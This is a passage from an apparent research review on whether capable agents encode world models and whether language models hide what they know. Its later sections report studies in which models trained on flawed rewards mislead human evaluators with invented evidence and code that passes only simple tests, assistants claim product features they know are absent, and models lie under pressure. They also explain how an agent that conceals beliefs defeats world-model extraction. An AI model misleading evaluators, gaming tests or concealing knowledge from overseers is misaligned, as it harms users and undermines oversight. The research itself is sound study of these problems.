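To prove this, Richens and colleagues set the agent tasks that force it to choose between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.3. Its goal is to go to the door and push it ten times, returning after each push. The robot's first turn commits it to one of two ways of achieving the goal. If it turns left, the door must open at most *r* times, and if it turns right, the door must open more than *r* times.

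For *r* = 2, the chance that the door opens at most twice is 0.38, so the robot should turn right. For *r* = 3, the chance that it opens at most three times is 0.65, so the robot should turn left. An observer who sees only that the robot switches from right to left at *r* = 3 can conclude that the door opens with probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes and a switch at *r* = 30, the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306.

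An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong value of *r*, but not far from the right one. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an option that succeeds only half as often as the better one. In the task with ten pushes, it can therefore turn either way at *r* = 2 and *r* = 3, where the two options have fairly similar chances of success. At *r* = 4 the chances are 0.85 for left and 0.15 for right, so it has to turn left. At *r* = 1 they are roughly reversed, so it has to turn right. This makes the observer's estimate rougher, but longer tasks make it more precise.

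The formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth of goals, *n* | P = 0.5, δ = 0 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.5 | P = 0.01, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.224 | 0.316 | 0.044 |
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate world model if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9 and goals of depth 501, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the error for P = 0.5 is still at most 0.1. For an agent that rarely fails, the formula sets a higher limit on the error than necessary, because the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, as in the example with the door.

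For a rare event, the limit on the error can be larger than the event's probability, P. At depth 101, the limit is 0.014 when P is 0.01, so an agent could act as if the event never happened and still satisfy the theorem. The limit falls below P only when *n* − 1 is more than 2(1 − P)/P(1 − δ). For a perfect agent, that requires a depth of 200 when P is 0.01 and about two million when P is one in a million. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may not have to learn some unlikely transitions.

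### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1. This might have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues separately studied myopic agents, which only have to achieve the right result immediately after their first action. They proved that even a perfect myopic agent need not have a world model, because its policy places no limits on the transition probabilities.

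For example, if the robot's only goal is to be through the door at the next step, it needs to know only whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It will push whether the success rates are 90% for pushing and 50% for pulling, or 2% and 1%.

This exception may cover some systems that people train. If an overseer rates an assistant on one answer at a time, and each answer counts as a single action, the assistant needs to know only which answer would get the highest rating. If the same assistant writes its answer in many steps, using tools and checking the results, its task is no longer myopic. Whether the main theorem then applies depends on how many different tasks of this kind the assistant can perform well.

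### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which most transitions were impossible. They trained an agent on records of random behaviour there, using longer records to make it more capable. For each version of the agent, they found the greatest depth at which its average failure rate was at most 0.04. They used a simplified form of their method to extract the transition probabilities from that version's policy, and repeated each experiment ten times with new training records.

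Agents that could handle deeper goals yielded more accurate models, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem would suggest. Success on average was enough for the extraction to work, even though none of the agents met the theorem's conditions. At every depth, each agent failed completely on some goals, so its maximum failure rate was 1 and the formula set no limit on the error.

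The result suggests that the method may work on imperfect systems, though the environment was tiny. It is weaker evidence about the incentive to learn, because the agents learned from records that already covered the environment. An agent trained on reward has to gather its own experience and may stop exploring too early, as AIXI can.

Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that no training method can produce a general agent without a world model. They also compare it with the earlier result on adapting to changed surroundings, which requires strictly more knowledge. Suppose each state consists of the weather and the amount of traffic. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is to follow from each action. It doesn't need to know whether rain slows the traffic at that moment or the two merely occur together, unless it also has to cope when somebody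 closes the roads.

### Random policies and hidden states

The main theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and that it observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

An agent that knows nothing can choose between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" by tossing a coin. Exactly one of the two is true, so it succeeds half the time. No policy can succeed more than twice as often, so the agent's failure rate is never above 0.5. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. His limit on the error is larger than the original one and grows as δ approaches 0.5. For P = 0.5 and 100 trials, it is about 0.12 at δ = 0.4 and 0.18 at δ = 0.49.

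Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. His goals have only two alternatives, such as "either the door opens at the first push or it stays shut four times in a row", while the original proof uses an enormous number, one for each pattern of successes and failures. If the door opens with probability *p*, the chances of these two alternatives are *p* and (1 − *p*)⁴. If a perfect agent prefers the single opening to four failures, but prefers three failures to the single opening, *p* must be between about 0.28 and 0.32. With goals like these, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/*n*.

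Cifuentes proved that the transition probabilities are still recoverable when the agent sees only part of the environment, even if every state looks the same to it. In his proof, the agent chooses one of the two options with its first action and then moves at random. This works because the goals set no time limit, and random movement eventually takes the agent to the right place as often as necessary. The agent has to know only which outcome is more likely, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

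This works because the goals refer to the real state of the environment. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. He leaves open which probabilities an agent would need to know in less extreme cases.

The distinction also matters when the overseer who sets the reward has only a partial view. A person judged Lang and colleagues' agent from its installation log, so the agent's goal amounts to "the log shows no errors", which is a goal about an observation. To achieve it, the agent has to predict the log, but it needs to predict whether the installation will work only where that affects the log.

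### Average performance and bets

Competence at every goal is a demanding requirement, and the agents in the 20-state experiment did not meet it. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over some range of tasks. He calls his results "selection theorems", a term he takes from Wentworth, because they describe what any process that selects for performance must also select for.

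Nayebi reduces prediction to betting. The agent bets for or against some event, such as the door opening more than *r* times, and wins if it is right. Suppose the better side of a bet wins 80% of the time. An agent that picks the worse side with probability *w* wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6*w*, which is lower than the best possible 0.8 by a fraction of 0.75*w*. If this shortfall averages 3% over such bets, the agent picks the worse side only 4% of the time. When the odds are nearly even, picking the worse side barely lowers the agent's chance of winning, so an observer can infer little about what the agent knows from its good performance.

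Nayebi shows that when an agent fully observes its environment, a small average shortfall on these bets again makes the transition probabilities approximately recoverable, even if the agent acts partly at random. But his limit applies to the average error over all the probabilities, so a few errors could still be large. For example, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. If an agent were completely wrong about 20 of them and perfect on the rest, its average shortfall would be at most 1%, and those 20 could include any that an overseer would prefer it not to know.

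When the agent sees only part of the environment, simple bets are not enough to reveal its world model. Suppose a hidden fact makes a light turn green later with a probability of 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another. An agent should bet on green in both, so its bets don't distinguish the worlds. Nayebi proved that in some environments no bet of this kind can distinguish them. His solution is to let the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat this with different chances. If the agent prefers the bet to a lottery with a 65% chance of winning, but prefers a lottery with a 75% chance to the bet, it is treating the event's probability as about 0.7. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error in this estimate is at most 0.05 if the agent chooses perfectly, and at most 0.15 if its average shortfall is 1%.

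Another of his theorems concerns memory. One agent has watched somebody empty a box, and another has watched somebody fill it. Both now see the box closed. If an agent's memory doesn't distinguish these two histories, it has to bet the same way in both on whether the box is full. Suppose the box is full with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after the other. The agent then wins half its bets on average, 37.5% fewer than the 80% it could have won. An agent that performs better than this must remember what it saw.

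An agent can perform perfectly without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines whether a lamp lights when someone sets a switch. In one world, the lamp lights on heads in either switch position. In another, it lights on heads if the switch is down and on tails if the switch is up. In both worlds the lamp lights half the time in either switch position, so an agent can do equally well without knowing which world it is in. But if the lamp has just lit with the switch down, it would also have lit with the switch up in the first world, but not in the second. Nayebi uses a similar pair of worlds to show that recovering the transition probabilities is not, in general, enough to answer such counterfactual questions.

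He also states that no theorem of this kind can prove an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test. If no task depends on whether the box is full, the agent has no need to remember it. Research on value equivalence led to the same conclusion by showing that many false models support perfect planning on a limited set of tasks.

### How much a single reward requires

Turner had in mind an agent with one reward, but these theorems require an agent that can pursue many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) criticise the class of goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem as unnatural and ask how much an agent must know to maximise just one reward.

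Harwood and colleagues considered an environment with *n* states (here *n* no longer means depth) and *m* actions, where each state has a fixed reward. An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities treats every possible environment as equally likely, and then learns which policy is best. They proved that learning the best policy gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

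A policy picks one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, so there are *m*ⁿ policies. Relabelling the actions turns an environment in which one policy is best into an environment in which another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore cuts the number of possible environments by a factor of *m*ⁿ, which gives *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, however far ahead the agent looks.

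For 20 states and 5 actions this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 probabilities that can vary independently, and recording them to the nearest tenth would take more than 2,000 bits. A perfect maximiser of one reward therefore has to contain some information about its environment, but only a small fraction of the information needed to simulate it. Writing down the best action in each state takes the same 46 bits, so the agent needs nothing beyond the policy itself.

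The criticism that the goals are unnatural is partly fair, since nobody would train a robot to open a door at most 30 times out of 100. Richens and colleagues partly answer it in advance. Their proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition, and they expect many other sets of tasks to also work. Cifuentes's goals, which have two alternatives each, support this. But nobody has yet shown that the tasks developers use to train real systems form such a set.

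### What the theorems establish about Turner's claim

Turner expected agents whose capabilities generalise to have good world models. The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly supports this, since it shows that if an agent's skill carries over to enough different long-term goals, its policy must encode accurate transition probabilities. The theorem doesn't establish whether training on reward produces such wide-ranging skill, and the result of Harwood and colleagues shows that a single reward doesn't require it.

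The theorem also limits how well an agent can do with a distorted model. Suppose the sticky door really opens half the time, but the agent acts as if the probability were 0.3. The formula then implies that, for some goal of depth 101 or less, the agent's chance of success is at most an eighth of the best possible. For example, if the agent is offered a choice between "at most 40 openings in 100 pushes" and "more than 40", it picks the first, which has about a 3% chance of success. In the sum at the start, *a* is the reward that an agent can earn by using a fact, and it can be very large for an agent with many long-term goals. Such an agent would do better by not knowing the fact only if it faced heavy disapproval.

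An agent loses reward for getting a fact wrong only if somebody sets it a goal that depends on the fact and judges the result by what really happened. An overseer who doesn't want an agent to know something may also disapprove when it succeeds at tasks that require the knowledge. Training would then favour failure at those tasks. The agent would no longer be competent at every goal, so the theorem would place no limit on its errors. Nayebi's version would still apply if those tasks were a small share of all the tasks, but it would allow the errors.

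The theorems also do not show that an agent uses the information or would report it. Richens and colleagues write that they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, and they make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows. Someone with the policy and enough time can calculate the transition probabilities from it, but the network may contain nothing that resembles a list of them.

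They suggest a use for this in AI safety. Overseers could extract a world model from an agent that understands its environment better than they do, and the extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. The method relies on the agent's choices in the either-or tasks rather than its reports, so it seems to avoid the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But an agent that knows the door opens half the time, and consistently acts as if the probability were 0.3, has the same policy as an agent that believes the probability is 0.3. The method gives the same estimate for both, so it can't distinguish concealment from distortion.

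Richens and colleagues consider a variant in which the agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs, whether or not they are true. Their method then recovers those beliefs, so it would reveal a distorted model. It would not reveal the model of an agent that conceals its beliefs by not acting on them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate what an agent knows, and that examining the activity inside its network may succeed where their method fails.

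## What trained networks turn out to represent

Richens and colleagues suggested that a network's internal activity might reveal knowledge that its choices don't. Other researchers were already looking for world models inside trained networks, mostly small ones that navigate houses or play games.

### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a much smaller program that researchers train to work out some fact from those numbers. For example, they might record the activations of a robot's network at thousands of moments, label each moment by whether the robot had just hit a wall, and train the probe on most of the records. If the probe then identifies collisions in the remaining records, the activations contain information about collisions. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each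 possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small network that can do more calculation of its own.

A probe can be accurate when the network hasn't computed the fact itself, because even an untrained network passes on some of its input, and the probe may compute the fact from that. Researchers therefore run the same kind of probe on an untrained network or on the raw input, and compare the scores.

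The network may also contain information it doesn't use. A delivery robot's activations might reveal the colour of every door it passes, even if the colour never affects its route. To test whether a network uses a fact, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change the activations to represent a different fact and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

### Agents trained only on reward

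If reward alone can lead an agent to build a world model, researchers should be able to find one in an agent trained only on reward. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses, using a network with no map-like component. The agents received only the goal's position and their own position and heading, and they earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there.

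In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts. They scored 62.9% for efficiency, a measure that compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. A hand-written program scored 46% by walking straight towards the goal and following any wall it hit, even with an oracle telling it which way to turn. The agents relied heavily on memory. Agents that could remember only the latest observation almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

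The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether they had hit something on the last step. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96% accuracy.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a second blind agent, which began each journey with the memory that the first agent had built up on the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0% for efficiency, about 13 points higher than when it started with an empty memory or with one produced by an untrained network on the same path. The first agent's memory therefore explains more than half of the second agent's improvement over the first. It was just as useful for the journey back. The memory thus held enough information about the house to guide an agent. However, the second agent was specially trained to read it, so the result doesn't show that the first agent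 used all of that information.

A separate network could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. On average, the area shared by its plan and the real one was 32.5% of the total area the two covered, compared with 12.5% when it used the memory of an untrained network. The memory was also selective. When the researchers used it to reconstruct where the agent had been, they made larger errors for detours that had looped back on themselves. The work on value equivalence suggests this would happen, because a detour that led nowhere has little bearing on the rest of the journey.

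The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. Floor plans drawn from their memory overlapped slightly less with the real ones than plans drawn from an untrained network's memory (40.1% against 42.9%), but scored higher on a measure that weights open floor and obstacles equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that map-building emerges only when a task has no easier solution. The test on causal diagrams suggests a similar explanation, since the value of knowing a fact depends on what else the agent observes, and an agent that can see a wall gains less by remembering it.

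The range of training tasks also mattered. In a further experiment, the researchers trained each agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents learned almost perfect routes but never reached the goal in a new house, because they had used reward to learn one layout without learning how to learn others.

An agent that plans needs to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such predictions in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its actions would do. It trained on 250 million moves.

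Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions improved during the wait, as they would if the agent were searching for a solution.

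The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers altered its activations to represent that it would never use the short route and would set off on the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of the first set of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of the second. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in only 28% to 34% of the first set and 4% to 32% of the second. The agent was therefore using these predictions to choose its moves.

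This is good evidence that reward alone can produce planning, though the conditions were favourable. The network's layers had the same grid layout as the board, which made it easier for the agent to keep track of each square and for the researchers to find what it had stored. The researchers found similar signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different design, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their probes tested only for what the agent expected to do, so the results don't show how well it could predict the outcome of moves it would never consider.

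### MuZero's model of unfamiliar actions

That question is easier to answer for MuZero, because its learned model is a separate component researchers can run on any series of actions. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For many series of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the actions would actually bring.

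MuZero's model was very accurate over a few steps of the agent's own behaviour, but its errors grew over longer horizons. Although MuZero's training is meant to make the model value equivalent, it wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its training data. The researchers also ranked every possible sequence of eight actions (four in the spacecraft task and Breakout) by how likely the agent was to choose it, and the model predicted rewards less accurately for less likely sequences. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

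Errors of this kind can prevent an agent from improving. If its model predicts a low reward for an unfamiliar plan that is actually good, further search with the same model won't correct the mistake. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that its policy already favours. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so the search treated all actions alike. Planning then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It partly worked in the cart task, but much less well than the same search using the real rules. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy alone in the cart and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. They concluded that the guidance helps partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate.

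The study covered only three games, all without chance events or hidden information. Its planning test was also harder than MuZero's normal operation, because it replaced MuZero's learned estimates of future reward with simulated play. Still, the results agree with the theory of value equivalence, under which a model has to be right only for the policies that training uses. They also suggest a limit on what an overseer could learn by examining such a model, because it would be least reliable about what would happen if the agent departed from its usual behaviour, which is often what the overseer most wants to know.

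### The board inside Othello-GPT

Other networks learn by prediction, without any reward. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves. Each move appeared only as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

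One version of the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 games between strong human players. The first version's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, and the second version's 5.17%. A third version tested whether the network was just repeating games it had seen. Its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

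A nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the activations. At the best layer, it misread 1.7% of squares (about one per board) for the network trained on random games and 9.4% (about six per board) for the one trained on expert games, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations of the network trained on random games so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked at least as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

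Linear probes had failed to identify whether a disc was black or white, with error rates of at least 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used a linear probe to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, and it was correct for 99.6% of squares. A probe can therefore miss information that is easy to read in another form. They studied only the network trained on random games, so a better probe might also find more information in the one trained on expert games.

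They also found that the network didn't always rely on its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, which suggests that it used both methods.

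Later papers disagree about how good these board models are. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an unsound world model look sound, and cites a study that found Othello-GPT's model fragmented.

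### A game with a "win" button

Readers on an online forum discussed why the network trained on expert games had a worse model of the board. One suggested first training a network to make legal moves, then freezing its layers and adding new ones that learn to play well, so that the finished network would have to rely on an accurate model.

Another commenter expected this to fail if training continued long enough. By the reasoning behind value equivalence, a perfect player could ignore everything about the board that never affected its best move. The commenter imagined a version of Othello in which the player can win on the first turn by pressing a button. The best agent would learn to press the button and would learn nothing else about the game.

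Turner replied that developers stop training real systems long before they reach this limit. He added that many different networks can carry out the same perfect policy, some with a world model and others with rules of thumb, so what matters is which kind training tends to produce. The commenter partly agreed, and expected most agents that face complicated tasks to keep traces of what they knew before. A large language model trained to control a robot would probably keep most of its irrelevant knowledge, because it has plenty of capacity. A smaller, faster model trained to copy that robot's behaviour might have none of it. The commenter also pointed to chess endgame databases, which contain perfect play for positions with few pieces but no recognisable chess concepts.

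The button argument is right about what reward requires, and it is consistent with Harwood and colleagues' result that the best policy for a single reward can contain very little information about the environment. The agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single house are a milder case. But the argument doesn't establish what training will produce, and Othello-GPT is poor evidence for it because neither version of the network learned from reward. The version with the worse board model had also seen about 1/180 as many games and still made illegal moves, so it may have learned less, rather than discarded knowledge that a good player doesn't need.

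### Good predictions from an incoherent model

A network trained to predict can also predict well without an accurate model of its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests for this in maps, games and logic puzzles, where the true world model consists of a fixed set of states and a rule for which state each step leads to. In a city's street map, for example, the junctions are the states and the turns are the steps.

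*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) summarises the 2024 paper's two tests as sequence compression and sequence distinction. The compression test checks whether the network treats two taxi routes alike when they end at the same junction, since the same onward journeys are possible after both. The distinction test checks whether, when two routes end at different junctions, the network recognises that some onward journeys are possible from only one of those junctions.

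The 2024 paper found that networks can give good taxi directions even though their implicit maps are incoherent, but that they do badly when there are detours. For example, a network might confuse two junctions that differ only in a side street used by one journey in a thousand. Its directions will almost always be right until a closed road sends every taxi down that street. An ordinary accuracy score barely reflects this weakness, because it counts each mistake only as often as the situation arises. MuZero's model had a similar weakness, since it was least accurate about actions the agent rarely took.

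These tests require a complete description of the true states. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a different test. Researchers repeatedly fit a pretrained network to small artificial data sets that are consistent with some world model, then look at how it fills in the cases each data set left out. If the network has learned that world model, its predictions should be consistent with the model's states, for instance by being similar for two situations that the model counts as the same. A network trained on the orbits of planets, for example, should extend new data in ways that fit Newton's mechanics. This test checks whether the network relies on the world model when it learns something new, whereas an ordinary probe looks for a fact in the activations.

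### Why this matters for language models

A language model gains most of its knowledge before developers apply any reward. They first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, penalises poor predictions on every subject the text covers, whether or not an overseer would want the model to know about it. But it favours accuracy about the text, so where most writers repeat the same mistake, the model does best to predict it.

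Turner's 2019 claim applies to such a system, if at all, only in the later stage, when developers use reward to change how the model behaves. Reward supplies much less information than text does. If a grader marks a 1,000-word answer right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit. If it instead learns to predict a text of that length, it gets a correction at every word. The marks for a million answers contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A model that uses tools also sees their results, but an update based only on reward doesn't train it to predict them.

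Even so, the blind agents and the Sokoban player started with no knowledge and learned from reward alone to keep track of walls and plan routes, though the blind agents needed about two billion steps of experience. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban agent's ability to revise its plans with the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to correct its own reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. Reward may therefore improve how a language model uses its knowledge more than it adds new facts.

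Knowledge that doesn't affect reward has a good chance of surviving training. Under the update rule that Turner discussed, reward doesn't change weights that never affect the model's answers. But a network uses many of the same weights for different subjects, so training that improves its answers on one subject can damage what it knows about another. The forum commenter's example suggests that the risk of losing knowledge is greater when developers train a small model to copy a large one on a narrow task, because the task doesn't require the rest of the large model's knowledge.

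Developers can also keep rewarding accuracy directly. The commenter suggested penalising the agent whenever it fails to reconstruct the state of the world from its own activations. He and colleagues expect that training a model to reconstruct what the agent observes might help it cope with unfamiliar situations when data are scarce, because observations contain more information than rewards. This training pushes the agent to model its surroundings even where they don't affect its reward. The model's accuracy then no longer depends entirely on what an overseer chooses to reward, though the model may still be incoherent, as the taxi example shows.

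The order of training also affects the objection to Turner. In the calculation at the start, an agent could avoid the overseer's disapproval by never learning the unwelcome fact. A language model has often learned the fact in pretraining, before anyone rates its answers. If raters then penalise it for mentioning the fact, it can avoid the penalty by changing what it says, without losing the knowledge.

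## What models know and what they say

To find out whether a language model hides what it knows, researchers need to measure what it knows separately from what it says. When the model says something false, they also have to rule out the simpler explanation that it doesn't know the statement is false.

### More approval without more correct answers

An early experiment measured only what models said and whether people believed it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a network trained to imitate human judgements, either of such arguments or of chatbot answers in general. The other model wrote programs. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average, but the researchers rewarded any program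 that passed the two simplest, because people in a pilot study had checked programs mostly with a few simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program:

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
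| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent at least as much effort on the later outputs, so they weren't being lazy. When the researchers rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and their incorrect outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

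After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One program that passed all the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

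These outputs looked better without being better, as one would expect from Lang and colleagues' theorem. But the experiment doesn't show concealment, because Wen and colleagues never measured whether the models could tell their wrong outputs from their right ones. A model can earn reward for passing two simple tests without knowing whether its program works in general, so ignorance remains a possible explanation. The researchers also tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on their own models it did little better than chance. This could mean that the activations didn't distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, or that the probe relied on the wrong signal.

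### Comparing claims with beliefs

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to say something else, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this distinction into a number. For each of many statements, they record the probability *p* that a model gives to its being true, and whether the model claims that it is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

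BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others are false, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it reverses all four claims, *r* is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's. If it claims that the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 are true and the other two are false, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1.

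Liang and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop assistant. A customer wants some feature, such as 5G on a phone, and can see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest item, then recorded how often it claimed that the item had the feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction:

| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
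|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, its claims were unfounded, but it wasn't hiding an answer. When the item lacked the feature, the researchers had told the assistant so, which ruled out ignorance. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions and measured its beliefs by the probability it gave to each possible first word of its reply. On this measure, its claims had come to match its beliefs less closely, and the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it.

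An assistant that knows the item lacks the feature but says the item has it is concealing a fact, by the definition used here. But the overall pattern looks more like indifference than lying. After training, the assistant said the item had the feature in most cases, whatever it knew, much like the inspecting agent that reports "no fault" every time because the overseer rarely checks. The indifference wasn't complete, since the assistant still made the claim more often when it was true.

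The index also misses paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant can say truthfully that a fund has had strong returns but leave out the risk. The index stays low because each claim agrees with the model's belief. Liang and colleagues counted paltering separately, with another model as judge. After RLHF, it became much more common, and the harm it did to customers' choices nearly doubled. The models tested were small and are now old, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

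*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with larger models. The researchers had people write pressure prompts, which give a model a reason to say something false, for example in text for a press statement. From each prompt they automatically generated a checkable statement, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". To separate lies from ignorance, they separately ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no statements. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and the model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. If the answers don't agree, the model counts as having no belief on the matter and therefore can't be lying.

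*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. They include pressure to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and pressure to stand by a falsehood the model told earlier. In another, the prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, so researchers don't have to ask the model what it believes.

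Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten they list, the share of cases in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. They also compared 27 models by training computation to see whether honesty rises with accuracy. Accuracy rose strongly with computation (rank correlation 0.87), but honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

The scoring may explain part of that negative figure, because it counts lies as a share of all statements, including those on which a model has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about half the statements and lies on 60% of those, or 30% of the total. A larger model has consistent beliefs about 90% of the statements and lies on 40% of those, or 36% of the total. The larger model scores worse, although it is more honest about what it believes. Ren and colleagues also calculate lying rates that exclude cases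 without a belief. Their main conclusion depends only on the weaker finding that greater knowledge did not make models honest.

MASK gives good evidence of concealment, because the same model states a fact in one setting and contradicts it in another. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. But that pressure comes from the prompt, so the results don't show that reward taught the models to lie. Some of the lies may come from following instructions too readily. Adding an instruction to be honest reduced lying by about 12 percentage points in one small model and 9 in another, but most of the lying remained.

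### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

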